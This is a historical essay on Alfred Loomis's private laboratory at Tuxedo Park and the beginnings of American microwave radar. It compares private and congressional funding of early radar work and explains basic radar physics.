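# Alfred Loomis's private laboratory at Tuxedo Park and the start of American microwave radar

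## Who was Alfred Loomis, and what was his laboratory at Tuxedo Park?

Alfred Lee Loomis (1887–1975) was an American lawyer, investment banker and amateur physicist. From the mid-1920s he owned and paid for the Loomis Laboratory at Tuxedo Park, a wealthy enclave about 40 miles north-west of Manhattan. In 1939 he turned it from pure science to military technology, and his staff built one of the first American microwave radar sets, meaning radar that uses wavelengths of roughly ten centimetres or less. The laboratory closed in November 1940, and its people moved to the new Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Loomis had helped to found the Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar under federal contract until the end of 1945.

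People usually tell Loomis's story as one about private money. Jennet Conant, whose 2002 biography *Tuxedo Park* brought him back to public notice, told PBS NewsHour that Loomis started the MIT laboratory "with his own money" and that Congress came in afterwards. In this account, private research decided the war before Congress had acted. Whether this is right depends on what Loomis paid for, who else was already paying for radar, what Congress had voted by the autumn of 1940, and what sort of laboratory Loomis had to offer when he took up radar.

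### Law, artillery and electric utilities

Loomis came from a family of New York physicians, prosperous but not exceedingly rich. He went to Yale, took a law degree at Harvard in 1912 and joined the New York firm of his older cousin Henry Stimson, who was secretary of war under President Taft and again during the Second World War. The physicist Luis Alvarez, a close friend for thirty-five years, wrote the fullest portrait of Loomis by someone who knew him. His *Alfred Lee Loomis*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, is written from a friend's point of view. According to Alvarez, Loomis built gliders and radio-controlled cars as a student, and as a young lawyer he used his Wall Street contacts to collect data on the newest European guns. When the United States entered the First World War, Loomis knew more about modern field artillery than his fellow officers did. The Army sent him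 to its Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and soon put him in charge of experimental research on exterior ballistics, the study of a shell's flight after it leaves the gun.

Gunners then had no convenient way to measure a shell's speed. Loomis and the physicist Paul Klopsteg devised the Aberdeen Chronograph to do this, and Loomis shared the 1921 patent. James Case (2002), in *Inside the "Cloistered Fiefdom" of an Unrelenting Gentleman Scientist*, credits him with Aberdeen instruments that ballisticians used for the next twenty-five years. Alvarez arrived too late to judge the device himself, but inferred from Loomis's pride in it that it must have been good.

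In 1919 Loomis left the law for finance. He and Landon Thorne, a bond salesman who had married Loomis's sister, took over Bonbright and Company, an investment bank that had nearly gone bankrupt. Electric companies needed large sums to build power stations and lines before customers had paid for any current. Bonbright put such companies together and sold their securities to investors, and within ten years it was the leading American bank in that business. In a C-SPAN interview about her book *Tuxedo Park*, Conant put its share at more than 15 per cent of all securities issues. Thorne was president and the firm's public face, while Loomis, the vice-president, held an equal share and planned the deals in the background.

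In every account, Loomis sold heavily before the crash of October 1929, but the accounts differ on when he sold and what he kept. Conant told PBS NewsHour that Loomis and Thorne began pulling out of stocks in 1928 and put the proceeds into long-term government bonds and cash. Steven Shapin, in *Talking with Alfred*, a review of Conant's biography, places the sale in the first few months of 1929. In PBS Wisconsin's documentary *The Secret of Tuxedo Park* (2018), a granddaughter says that Loomis finished a set of calculations on a ship to England, stood up, and announced that he would cable Thorne to sell everything and buy gold.

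The story that Loomis sold every share and waited in cash is probably too simple. In *Tuxedo Park to Greenwich*, the biologist Howard Lenhoff recalled Loomis saying in 1954 that around 1928 "we began selling most everything except utilities". Utilities were Loomis's whole business, so this was a large exception. Lenhoff was remembering a single remark long afterwards, but it fits Alvarez's report that Loomis was the major stockholder of Commonwealth and Southern, a big utility, in 1940. Loomis could have bought those shares cheaply after the crash, however, so they don't settle whether he held on to his utilities.

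The published figures for Loomis's wealth are estimates of what he gained during the Depression, not of his total fortune. Conant told C-SPAN that he made about $50 million between 1929 and 1934, but in the PBS Wisconsin film she put his Depression gains at $30 to $40 million. Philanthropy Roundtable gives a figure of more than $700 million in modern money. The Senate later took an interest in these profits. His spending is a rougher guide to his wealth. He and Thorne owned Hilton Head Island in South Carolina, and the two of them alone paid for a racing yacht of a class normally built by syndicates of very rich men.

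Loomis left Bonbright in 1933, according to the American Institute of Physics' entry *Alfred L. Loomis*, or retired in 1934, according to Conant. He was in his mid-forties and could now work on science full time, rather than only in the evenings and at weekends.

### A laboratory in a mansion

The laboratory grew out of Loomis's summer friendship with Robert W. Wood, whom many considered the most brilliant experimental physicist in America. The two had got to know each other at Aberdeen. Wood kept a laboratory in a barn at East Hampton, on Long Island, where Loomis had aunts to visit. Loomis called on him one afternoon in 1924 and, by Wood's account, was soon dropping in almost every day. Loomis then offered to pay for joint research if Wood had a project in mind that cost more than his physics department could afford.

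Wood suggested ultrasonics, the study of sound pitched too high to hear. The French physicist Paul Langevin had experimented with it during the war as a way to detect submarines, and his apparatus had killed fish at the Toulon naval arsenal. He had not taken the work beyond submarine detection, so anyone with a strong enough source of sound could still explore the physics, chemistry and biology.

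Loomis and Wood went to General Electric, whose research laboratory helped them get a generator. According to Acoustics Today's *The Dawn of Ultrasonics* (2019), it used two huge vacuum tubes of a type common in radio broadcasting and raised the voltage from the usual 2,000 volts to 50,000. It drove thick quartz plates, which vibrate when an alternating voltage is applied, and these produced two kilowatts of sound at 100,000 to 700,000 cycles a second. They installed the generator in Loomis's garage at Tuxedo Park, where they killed fish and mice with the sound waves, trying to find out whether the waves destroyed tissue or acted on the nerves.

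The garage was soon too small. In 1926 Loomis bought Tower House, a derelict stone mansion on a nearby hilltop, and gutted it. He put in a machine shop with its own mechanic, a dozen or more research rooms, and bedrooms for guests and collaborators. Wood moved his forty-foot spectrograph, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths, from the barn to the basement.

Conant says that the equipment was beyond the means of any university. That is hard to test, because neither she, in her interviews, nor Alvarez gives an annual running cost for the laboratory. The surviving evidence is the occasional price of a single purchase and a few hints of how generous Loomis was. During the Depression, he was the "anonymous friend" of the American Physical Society who paid the *Physical Review*'s publication charges for authors who could not afford them.

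Its guests made the laboratory famous. Loomis and Wood toured European laboratories in the summers of 1926 and 1928, and Loomis invited the people he had met to visit, providing first-class tickets. On 6 January 1928 he held a conference for the German physicist James Franck in the mansion's library and brought the participants to Tuxedo Park by private train. The papers filled sixty-five pages of the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*. Einstein, Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg came as guests of honour on other occasions.

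Britton Chance (2003), in *Tuxedo Park*, another review of Conant's book, remarks that the important scientists came mostly as visitors. Some young scientists and engineers worked at the laboratory all year. According to Conant, Garret Hobart, a wealthy neighbour with a taste for physics, ran it. Alvarez never saw the place and took much of his description from a former manager, P. H. Miller. Academics came for longer stretches, including the chemists William Richards and George Kistiakowsky, who began there as young Princeton teachers. By 1939 Loomis had a very good workshop, some capable people and an extraordinary range of contacts, but the laboratory was far from being an industrial research department.

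The laboratory was nonetheless productive. A bound volume of its publications from 1927 to 1937 contains sixty-six papers, an average of six a year. Twenty-one are on ultrasonics, beginning with Wood and Loomis's 1927 paper on the physical and biological effects of intense high-frequency sound. Another thirteen concern the microscope-centrifuge, which Loomis developed with the biologist E. Newton Harvey. It let biologists watch a cell deform as it spun, whereas previously they had to stop the machine before looking. Loomis signed only the first of these papers. Ten more deal with optical spectroscopy, Wood's speciality, and Loomis left the spectral analysis to others. Alvarez attributes this pattern to Loomis's temperament, saying that he liked to open up new subjects and had little wish to publish in mature ones.

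By the mid-1930s Loomis had left Wall Street and had time to study brain waves. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger had reported faint rhythmic voltages from the human head, but American physiologists could not reproduce them, and most apparently doubted they existed. Loomis detected the waves using the best amplifiers his industrial contacts could supply, inside a wire-mesh cage that kept out electrical noise. He and his colleagues then recorded sleeping subjects and showed that the pattern changes abruptly as sleep deepens, so an observer could tell from the trace alone when a sleeper had reached a stage at which even very loud noises would not wake him. His son Henry was a regular subject. Once, when the trace showed deep sleep, Loomis whispered that the boy's sailboat was on fire, and Henry leapt off the cot and tried to climb the wall.

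### Three pendulum clocks and a quartz crystal

An experiment with pendulum clocks shows how Loomis worked and what his money could do. In 1928 he visited the London workshop that made the Shortt clock, the most accurate pendulum clock then available. Five large observatories each owned one, and a sixth clock was almost finished. The price was £240, about $1,200. Loomis ordered three and immediately wrote a cheque for the first.

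A Shortt clock keeps time with a pendulum that swings almost undisturbed in a tank with most of the air pumped out. A second, ordinary pendulum clock does the counting. Every thirty seconds it releases a small lever, which falls against the pendulum in the tank and gives it a slight push. The lever's fall then corrects the ordinary clock if it has lagged.

Loomis stood his three clocks on separate brick piers that went down to bedrock. To his surprise, they beat in exact step for long periods. Each clock was shaking the others very slightly through the rock, although Loomis first suspected that the pendulums were attracting one another by gravity. He stopped the clocks from affecting one another by placing them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, facing inward.

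Loomis then needed a different kind of clock to compare with his pendulum clocks. Warren Marrison, at Bell Telephone Laboratories in Manhattan, had recently built one governed by a vibrating quartz crystal. Loomis had a private telephone line carry its signal, 1,000 cycles a second, over the 65 kilometres to Tuxedo Park. Duncan Agnew's *Time and tide* (2020) describes how the signal drove a rotating arm at exactly ten turns a second. Whenever a pendulum clock sent its half-minute pulse, a spark jumped from the arm and burned a hole in a slowly moving strip of paper. The position of the hole showed the pendulum clock's time relative to the quartz clock, to a thousandth of a second.

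The comparison was interesting because gravity affects the rate of a pendulum but not that of a quartz crystal. A pendulum's frequency varies with the square root of the strength of gravity, so a small fractional change in gravity changes the clock's rate by half that fraction. The Moon and the Sun alter gravity at a given place by at most one part in ten million as the Earth turns. A pendulum clock should therefore run very slightly fast and then slow about twice a day, with an accumulated error of no more than a fraction of a thousandth of a second.

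That is less than the smallest step Loomis's recorder could register, so only averaging could reveal it. Ernest Brown, an authority on the Moon's motion, and his student Dirk Brouwer took 147 days of hourly differences between one Shortt clock and the quartz. They sorted the roughly 3,500 readings into twenty-four groups by lunar hour, or how far the Moon had moved through its daily circuit of 24.8 hours, and averaged the 147 or so readings in each group. Random errors largely cancelled, while any variation that followed the Moon's daily circuit remained. Loomis paid for this stage as well, including the wages of the women who worked the desk calculators. Brown and Brouwer acknowledged that Brouwer's wife had done most of the computation.

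A wave remained, rising and falling twice each lunar day by about 0.16 milliseconds. The analysts found no clear variation when they compared the three pendulum clocks with one another, as expected if the Moon was affecting all three alike.

Alvarez says that Loomis had demonstrated the Moon's effect on pendulum clocks. Brown and Brouwer, publishing in 1931, were less sure. They wrongly believed that an Earth that yields to the tides should show an effect 1.87 times that of a rigid one, and they had measured roughly the rigid value. Agnew thinks they judged the result inconclusive. He calculated the effect with a modern tidal model for the same place and dates and got 0.178 thousandths of a second, ten per cent more than the measured value and almost exactly in phase with it. A smaller once-a-day variation in the data does not match the model. Even so, Agnew believes that this was the first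 measurement of tidal changes in the strength of gravity.

Loomis later applied what he had learned about synchronising distant clocks to LORAN, a wartime radio navigation system. By then he had given up pure science to work on radar.

### Echoes, wavelengths and appropriations

A radar set sends out radio waves and picks up the small part that an object reflects. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, and they must travel to the object and back, so each millionth of a second of delay means the object is another 150 metres away. The echo from an aircraft 15 kilometres away arrives after one ten-thousandth of a second.

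Pulsed radar uses that delay. It transmits a very short burst, stops, and times the echo. Continuous-wave Doppler radar transmits without a break and detects a change in frequency. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, just as the siren of an oncoming ambulance sounds higher in pitch. The shift equals twice the object's speed divided by the wavelength, so an aircraft approaching at 100 metres a second shifts ten-centimetre waves by 2,000 cycles a second. Hills and buildings produce no shift, so a moving aircraft stands out from them. But an unbroken wave has no starting point from which to time an echo, so a simple continuous-wave set shows that something is moving and how fast, but not how far away it is. Police speed radar is of this type, and so was the set that Loomis built.

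Radar echoes are extremely weak because the energy spreads out on the way to the target, and the reflected part spreads out again on the way back. If the distance doubles, the echo falls to a sixteenth of its strength. A radar therefore needs a powerful transmitter to detect distant targets.

Wavelength matters because it decides how large an antenna must be to form a narrow beam. A useful rule is:

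beam width in degrees ≈ 70 × wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna one metre across gives a beam about 7 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the better airborne sets in 1940, the same beam would need an antenna about 15 metres across, which no fighter could carry. A 7-degree beam is a little under two kilometres wide at a distance of 15 kilometres, narrow enough for a pilot to know roughly where to look. A broad beam gives a much less precise direction, and from an aircraft it also strikes the ground, whose echo can hide the target's. Engineers understood these advantages of short waves well before the war, but they knew how to generate high power only at long wavelengths.

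Loomis could pay for work on that problem by writing a cheque, whereas the federal government needed an appropriation, a law in which Congress makes public money available for a stated purpose. The Constitution requires one before any money leaves the Treasury, but the purpose can be broad, and Congress may let the president or a department choose the projects.

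## Who was already working on radar, and who paid for it?

American radar began under broad appropriations of this kind. The Navy was paying for experiments by 1930 and the Army soon afterwards, and both services had working sets before Loomis's laboratory built one. Private research therefore did not come first in radar generally. The claim that it did is stronger for radar at wavelengths of around ten centimetres, but the government had supported an earlier attempt at that too and then dropped it.

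### Pulses over the Potomac

In 1922 two Navy radio researchers, Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, noticed that a boat on the Potomac was reflecting their signals. They later led the radio work of the Naval Research Laboratory, which opened in Washington the next year, and in 1930 their colleague Lawrence Hyland found that aircraft reflected radio waves too. In *New Eye for the Navy*, Allison (1981) used the laboratory's notebooks and letters to reconstruct what followed. He was the laboratory's own historian and plainly admired it, but he quotes many records that are unflattering to the Navy.

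Until early 1934 the staff worked only on continuous-wave detection. The receiver had to be far from the transmitter, or the direct signal would swamp the echo, and a ship didn't have room to separate them. Young then persuaded Taylor to try pulses. A pulsed transmitter is off while the echo returns, so the two antennas can be close together.

The engineer Robert Page tested the idea in December 1934. He put the transmitter and receiver in neighbouring buildings and pointed both antennas across the river, while a small aircraft flew up and down at low altitude. Echoes appeared on his cathode-ray screen in the gaps between pulses. The trace was muddled because each outgoing pulse left the receiver ringing. The aircraft also had to come so close that an observer would have seen or heard it first. Page was disappointed for a couple of days, but his superiors thought the result was good enough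 to continue.

They had little money for the work. Congress gave the laboratory an annual appropriation, and the Navy's bureaus paid it for particular jobs out of their own funds. The Bureau of Engineering, which was responsible for the fleet's machinery and radio, paid for nearly all the radio work and wanted equipment it could install soon. In early 1935 its support for radar fell so low that Page, on Young's instructions, charged his new receiver to a communications project. The workshop then took until November to finish the receiver.

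With the new receiver, Page and his assistant, Robert Guthrie, picked up aircraft at 4 kilometres in April 1936 and at 27 kilometres by 6 May. That summer Page invented the duplexer, a switch that short-circuits the receiver during each pulse so that one antenna can both send and receive. In January 1939 the battleship *New York* carried the laboratory's first complete shipboard set, the XAF, to exercises in the Caribbean. Its operators detected aircraft up to 77 kilometres away and found destroyers making a mock torpedo attack at night with their lights out. Seven engineers had built the XAF in eight months for just over $25,000. The Navy ordered six copies from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which delivered the first production set in May 1940.

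### An extra $100,000

The laboratory demonstrated its continuous-wave equipment to a House subcommittee in 1934, and Congress provided more money, but for a wider purpose than radar alone. Some popular histories describe a grant for radar itself. *The Road To Radar*, in Invention & Technology, says the demonstration won the laboratory a "special appropriation."

The subcommittee on naval appropriations visited the laboratory in February 1934. Nobody recorded what its members thought of the equipment. About a year later Taylor and Harvey Hayes, who ran the laboratory's work on underwater sound, called on James Scrugham, an engineer by training and the subcommittee's most influential member. They asked for money for long-term research, "particularly in the field of microwaves and supersonics" (supersonics is an older name for ultrasonics). Scrugham promised nothing, but Taylor remembered him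 telephoning the following Monday to say that the committee had agreed to an extra $100,000.

The accounts support Taylor's claim. The laboratory's direct appropriation rose 51 per cent, from $204,916 in the year to June 1935 to $310,000 in the next. The U.S. Congress's naval appropriation act of 24 June 1935 provides the $310,000 for "laboratory and research work and other necessary work" of the laboratory. The clause sets aside $50,000 of it for temporary civilian scientists but does not name radar, microwaves or any other subject of research.

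That left the choice of projects to the Navy. According to Allison, the laboratory proposed to spend about $56,000 of the increase on scientific staff and $20,000 on workshop labour, spread over fifteen studies. It ranked microwaves first and radio detection of ships and aircraft ninth. The Bureau of Engineering moved radio detection up to third, and Page got Guthrie as a full-time assistant. Congress therefore helped pay for pulsed radar, although it had not voted money specifically for it. It also paid for microwave research, at the Navy's request, four years before Loomis turned to military work.

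Some members knew roughly what the laboratory was doing because they had seen an early version. Scrugham was keen on the military use of radio waves but not always well informed about it. At the hearings on the same year's budget, he told an admiral that German experimenters had reportedly stopped a car with some kind of energy wave. He asked whether the Navy could stop an aeroplane or a battleship in the same way, which the admiral doubted.

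After the Navy made the pulse project secret in June 1936, members of Congress would have learned little about it from an open hearing. When the laboratory's director, Admiral Harold Bowen, asked for more money for the 1941 budget, he referred to "the wide application of radio for other purposes than communication". Scrugham replied that Bowen had covered the matter quite adequately. Congress raised the laboratory's appropriation from $370,000 to $653,350. It was therefore paying for radar, but other members and voters could hardly have learned this from its public proceedings.

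### The Army tries nine centimetres

The Army began with short wavelengths. William Blair, who directed the Signal Corps Laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, had studied microwaves for his doctorate and believed in their advantages. In 1931 he took up a project titled "Position Finding by Means of Light", which soon covered infrared rays and microwaves. At first the infrared work went better. In 1935 the laboratories tracked the heat of the liner *Normandie* to 30,000 yards, according to Dulany Terrett's official Army history, *The Signal Corps: The Emergency* (1956).

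In 1934, Irving Wolff of RCA brought a microwave transmitter to the New Jersey coast for trials. It used a nine-centimetre magnetron, an early and weak relative of the cavity magnetron of 1940, and a dish-shaped reflector to form the beam. The equipment tracked a truck on the parade ground and a boat off Sandy Hook. Terrett thinks this may have been the first successful microwave radar in the United States. If so, RCA and the Army share the credit. RCA had started its microwave research in about 1932 in the general hope that it would be profitable, and the Signal Corps had invited Wolff to show the equipment as a means of communication. Wolff recalled that the Army men then asked whether it could detect a boat.

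The equipment could detect echoes, but only at short distances. William Hershberger, the engineer in charge of the tests, tried one tube after another, but echoes weaken so steeply with distance that a slightly better tube added very little range. About five men worked on the problem, all part-time.

In 1936 the Signal Corps turned to pulses, and by the autumn it had given up microwaves for wavelengths of 1.5 to 3 metres, where it could buy tubes with enough power. The War Department declared aircraft detection to be of the highest priority but refused to add funds for it. Instead, the Army took the $80,000 that the project received that July from other work in the Signal Corps' annual budget, which Congress had voted.

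By December 1936 the engineers could track aircraft to 11 kilometres. The following May they showed the equipment to the secretary of war, Harry Woodring, and detected a bomber in the dark. According to the U.S. Army, the Signal Corps then received the development money it needed. It used the money to develop the SCR-268, for aiming searchlights and guns, and the SCR-270, a long-range warning set that could detect large aircraft at 190 kilometres. Manufacturers had contracts for both by August 1940.

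### Chain Home and the German sets

Britain started later than the United States but put radar to use sooner. In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, and his assistant Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft reflected a detectable amount of energy from a radio transmitter at Daventry. The Air Ministry had asked for a way to stop German bombers, and the government paid for development with very little argument. By spring 1939 it had Chain Home, a line of twenty warning stations covering the whole east coast. They used wavelengths of 11 to 13 metres and transmitting towers about 110 metres high, which was acceptable for fixed stations.

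Germany also had both main kinds of radar by 1939. Its Freya sets gave early warning of aircraft, and its Würzburg, designed to direct anti-aircraft guns, was ready for production.

### Short waves and weak tubes

The table sets out the wavelengths of the main American and British equipment, along with who paid for it.

| Equipment | Wavelength | Position at the end of 1939 | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
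| Chain Home | 11–13 m | In service | British government |
| SCR-270 | 2.7 m | In development | US Army |
| XAF | 1.5 m | Tested at sea, copies on order | US Navy |
| British night-fighter radar | 1.5 m | In 30 aircraft, with poor results | British government |
| Bell Laboratories' set | 43–60 cm | Demonstrated, Navy contract begun | AT&T, then US Navy |
| Signal Corps and RCA trials | 9 cm | Abandoned in 1936 | US Army and RCA |

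Because the XAF used longer waves, it needed an antenna about five metres square, which was so heavy that only a battleship or an aircraft carrier could mount it high enough. By the rule for beam width, its beam was about 20 degrees wide. At a wavelength of ten centimetres, an antenna 35 centimetres across would have produced a beam of the same width. The British still put radar sets that used 1.5-metre waves into aircraft, but they did not have a good radar for night fighters until the autumn of 1940.

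The Navy knew about these advantages. In 1933 William Parsons, an ordnance officer stationed at the Naval Research Laboratory, proposed using very short waves to find the range of gun targets, and asked for $5,000 a year. The Bureau of Ordnance replied that it could not afford to take part. The Bureau of Engineering advised leaving such work to a commercial company, since progress depended on better vacuum tubes, which companies were developing.

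Congress's extra money let the laboratory try despite this advice. In April 1937 its engineers took two short-wave sets to sea on the destroyer *Leary*. The 25-centimetre set detected nothing beyond two kilometres, and the 60-centimetre set produced no results in rough weather. A pulsed 1.5-metre set on the same ship detected aircraft at about 25 kilometres. The laboratory stopped trying to build continuous-wave microwave radar and kept only a small general study of microwaves, with three to five full-time staff. It would wait for industry to produce better tubes.

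The telephone company AT&T took up the work instead. In July 1937 the Navy showed its pulsed radar to engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. One of them, E. L. Nelson, said that Bell would probably never have started such a project, and that the Navy's researchers were lucky to have no board of directors to satisfy. AT&T's directors nevertheless decided to enter the field at the company's expense. Mervin Kelly, later head of Bell Laboratories, explained that Navy contracts did not then allow such speculative research. By mid-1939 Bell's engineers could detect targets at about 25 kilometres, and the Navy gave the company a contract.

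In the usual account of Loomis, private money carried the work until it was good enough for the government to buy. That account fits AT&T rather well, although AT&T was building on results that the Navy had already paid for, and its waves were still four to six times longer than ten centimetres. In April 1938 a manager at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, complained to Page that the head of the Army's Signal Corps had no interest in waves this short, and that the Navy's interest amounted to an occasional visit.

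Despite its secrecy, the Navy shared some of its radar work with civilian engineers, as the visits from Bell show. It also briefed RCA in 1937. Secrecy did exclude people without a Navy connection, and it probably limited what the Army and Navy told each other. Allison found little sign that the two services' laboratories exchanged information on radar between 1936 and late 1940, although Page, who read Allison's manuscript, insisted that a good deal of the Navy's knowledge had reached the Army.

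Taylor's group had published the principles of continuous-wave detection in 1933 and received a patent on it in 1934, before the secrecy began. An independent experimenter in 1939 could therefore look up this older method, which Loomis would use, but not the Navy's work on pulses.

### A hundred dollars a year at Stanford

Loomis could also draw on work that neither service had paid for. The most useful was the klystron, the microwave tube that his staff would build into their radar. Russell Varian, an engineer, and his brother Sigurd, a former airline pilot, developed it at Stanford University with the physicist William Hansen, Russell's former roommate. According to History San José's *Perham Collection Creator Profile*, Stanford gave the brothers laboratory space and $100 a year for equipment in return for half of any royalties from their patents. Electronic Design's *Russell and Sigurd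 Varian* reports that their colleague Edward Ginzton remembered the same terms.

The klystron avoided a basic problem that ordinary radio tubes have at short wavelengths. In an ordinary tube, a varying voltage controls a stream of electrons. At a wavelength of ten centimetres, the voltage goes through three billion cycles a second, so it reverses before the electrons can cross the tube and can no longer control them properly.

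The Varians' tube makes use of the time electrons take to travel through it. A beam of electrons first passes through a small metal cavity, where an alternating voltage speeds some up and slows others down. The beam then drifts through an empty stretch, where the faster electrons catch up with slower ones ahead and form bunches. One bunch reaches a second cavity each cycle and gives up energy to it as microwaves. If some of this output returns to the first cavity, the tube keeps itself oscillating.

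Sperry Gyroscope, a company that made instruments for ships and aircraft and supplied the Army with bomb sights, saw the klystron's value and contracted with the inventors for further work. In 1939 Hansen and the Varians were already using klystrons to develop a Doppler radar in a room of Stanford's physics building, and a photograph in the Calisphere archive shows the apparatus there. They announced the klystron to the public the same year. By February 1941 a newspaper report, reproduced in Papers Past's *SECRET MILITARY WEAPON*, had described it as an "invisible searchlight" for finding bombers at night. A buyer could therefore get a microwave source, though not yet a powerful one, without access to military secrets.

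The other useful work was at MIT, and it too had begun on a rich man's estate. Colonel Edward Green, who had inherited a fortune from his mother, the investor Hetty Green, opened Round Hill, his property on the Massachusetts coast, to MIT's researchers in the 1920s and supported their experiments. Edward Bowles, an electrical engineer, led the radio work there, which included studying how short waves behave and how to guide aircraft through fog. A narrow radio beam would be valuable for guiding aircraft. After Green died in 1936, Bowles and his colleagues continued to study microwaves at MIT. Loomis's staff, who had spent a decade on ultrasonics, clocks and brain waves, lacked the MIT group's knowledge of antennas and short-wave circuits.

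In 1939, ten-centimetre radar was the part of the American effort that lacked serious public money. Sets working at about that wavelength would be small enough for an aircraft and precise enough to direct guns. The services had tried short waves, found the tubes too weak, and put their limited funds into longer-wave sets that already worked. More money might have produced a better tube sooner, but neither service was prepared to take that risk. Congress was not the cause of the shortage, since its naval subcommittee had agreed within days when Taylor asked for microwave money in 1935.

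## What military research did Loomis pay for in 1939 and 1940?

Between the spring of 1939 and the autumn of 1940, the only military project that Loomis clearly paid for himself was a ten-centimetre radar set that could detect a light aircraft. He bought klystrons, brought in engineers from MIT, and had them and his own staff build the set. Few others in America were spending money on ten-centimetre radar when he took it up. In the same period he helped raise a very large sum for a new cyclotron, a machine that speeds up atomic particles, and planned to find money for work on a nuclear chain reaction.

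### From brain waves to radar

Loomis heard about Germany from the European physicists who came to Tuxedo Park. In PBS Wisconsin's film, his granddaughter Jacqueline Quillen remembers him saying that the real warning came in 1938, by which time no Jew in Germany could hold an academic post. He began offering to pay for refugee scientists' passage across the Atlantic, and he housed several of them and found them jobs.

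According to the film, Loomis turned to military work after Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi visited the mansion on the afternoon of 16 January 1939 with the news that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. Loomis then resolved to overcome Germany's lead in science. This account is hard to believe. Bohr's ship docked in New York that same day, and he had promised Otto Frisch to keep quiet until Frisch and Lise Meitner had sent off their paper explaining the result. Fermi later recalled hearing the news from Willis Lamb, a colleague at Columbia University who had picked it up in Princeton. Loomis knew both Bohr and Fermi and probably learned about fission early, but Fermi can hardly have brought him the news on that date.

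Accounts also differ on who suggested radar, and both come from Jennet Conant. She told C-SPAN in 2002 that Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had recently become president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, asked Loomis as a favour to look into microwave radar. In the later PBS Wisconsin film, she credits Karl Compton, the president of MIT. Compton had a group working on the subject but could not afford the equipment or aircraft it needed. Loomis was confiding in both men at the time, so he may well have heard the idea from both. The Compton version better explains why MIT engineers were working at Tuxedo Park by the following year.

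The Army and Navy were both developing radar sets with money from Congress, but they had given up on ten-centimetre radar because their tubes were too weak. Conant told C-SPAN that the work needed a private backer because Congress was not funding such research, since America was not in the war. That is wrong about radar as a whole and closer to the truth about ten-centimetre radar, though neutrality had little to do with the services' decision to give it up.

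According to the film, Loomis began to study radar in the spring of 1939. He can't have given up everything else, although the film says he dropped all his other experiments. Alvarez heard him lecture on brain waves to the Berkeley physics department that year, and by then Loomis was also deeply involved in plans for the cyclotron. Radar took up more of his time as the months passed. The film places the trials of his radar set in the summer of 1940, more than a year after he started reading about the subject.

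### Klystrons, a truck and a golf course

The klystrons came from Sperry Gyroscope, which had bought an interest in the patents and built a small factory at San Carlos, near Stanford. Alvarez says that Loomis was the factory's first customer and arrived with his chequebook in hand, as he had at the clockmaker's workshop in London. He does not say how much Loomis paid. Stanford and Sperry had already covered the cost of developing the tube, so Loomis could buy a finished product and start building straight away.

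A klystron of 1940 produced only about one watt at a wavelength of ten centimetres, roughly what a small torch bulb uses. The Army had given up on nine-centimetre waves in 1936 because its tubes were too weak. Loomis's staff had a better tube but faced the same problem.

Loomis's staff had help from MIT. President Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) in June 1940 to pay civilian scientists for military research. The NDRC's report *Radar* (1946) describes how a small group of physicists and engineers spent that summer at the Loomis Laboratory, exploring ways to produce, detect and use microwaves. Several came from MIT's department of electrical engineering, where Edward Bowles and his colleagues had studied short waves for years. Loomis provided the klystrons, the workshop and a place to test the results, and the MIT engineers brought experience that his own staff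 lacked.

It is unclear who paid the MIT men that summer. If MIT kept paying them, Loomis did not cover the whole cost of even his most private military project. By then he also chaired the Microwave Committee, the NDRC's section on microwave radar, so he had worked on radar purely as a private citizen for little more than a year, from the spring of 1939 to the middle of 1940.

The group mounted the set in a truck. According to the PBS Wisconsin film, it was a diaper-delivery truck, which they painted in Tuxedo Park's colours as a disguise. They drove it onto the golf course and aimed the set at cars on a nearby road. Cars were convenient first targets because they were large, made of metal, and moved along a known line at a fairly predictable speed. Next they took the truck to a local airfield and tried the set on light aircraft. Loomis's youngest son, Henry, flew an aeroplane for them to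 track, so they could choose its course and speed and compare them with what the set showed.

Alvarez, who saw the set working a few months later, wrote that it could detect planes but not measure their distance. Its range was probably between those of two other sets, which would mean that it could follow a light aircraft for a few kilometres at best. In the mid-1930s the Army's engineers, using weaker tubes at a wavelength of about nine centimetres, had detected ships at 900 metres and vehicles at about 75 metres. In February 1941 the Radiation Laboratory's first set designed for aircraft, with a far more powerful tube, followed a small plane to 4 kilometres (2½ miles), and by March it reached about 10 kilometres (6 miles). An aircraft flying at 45 metres a second covers three kilometres in just over a minute.

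According to the NDRC's report, the summer's work was a good start but the results were discouraging on the whole. No vacuum tube could produce microwave pulses strong enough for a practical radar. Loomis directed the report's preparation and signed its foreword, and he had no obvious reason to play down his own laboratory's achievements.

### A tone of 900 hertz

Loomis's set was a continuous-wave Doppler radar. Suppose that an aircraft flies straight towards such a set at 45 metres a second, about 160 kilometres an hour. The waves travel out to the aircraft and back again, so their path gets shorter by 90 metres every second. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, those 90 metres hold 900 waves. The receiver therefore gets 900 more waves each second than the transmitter sends out:

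shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength = 2 × 45 ÷ 0.1 = 900 hertz

One hertz is one cycle a second. The transmitter works at three billion hertz, so the shift is only about one part in 3.3 million. Nobody has to measure that directly, because a little of the transmitted wave leaks straight into the receiver and combines with the echo. The two waves drift in and out of step 900 times a second, and the receiver turns the resulting rise and fall in strength into a 900-hertz electrical signal. People can hear that frequency, so an operator with headphones would hear a steady tone. A car coming towards the set at 15 metres a second produces a lower tone, at 300 hertz.

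Only motion along the line to the set shifts the echo's frequency. An aircraft whose course makes an angle of 60 degrees with that line shortens the path at half the rate, so the shift falls to 450 hertz. An aircraft crossing the beam at right angles produces no shift, and for that moment the set cannot distinguish it from a hillside. The simplest sets also cannot distinguish approaching aircraft from receding ones, because echoes 900 hertz above and below the transmitted frequency produce the same tone.

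The tone does not indicate distance. Two identical aircraft, one at 1 kilometre and the other at 4, produce the same tone if they are approaching at the same speed. The nearer one's echo is 256 times stronger, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. But its strength also depends on the size of the aircraft and the angle from which the waves strike it, so loudness is not a reliable measure of distance.

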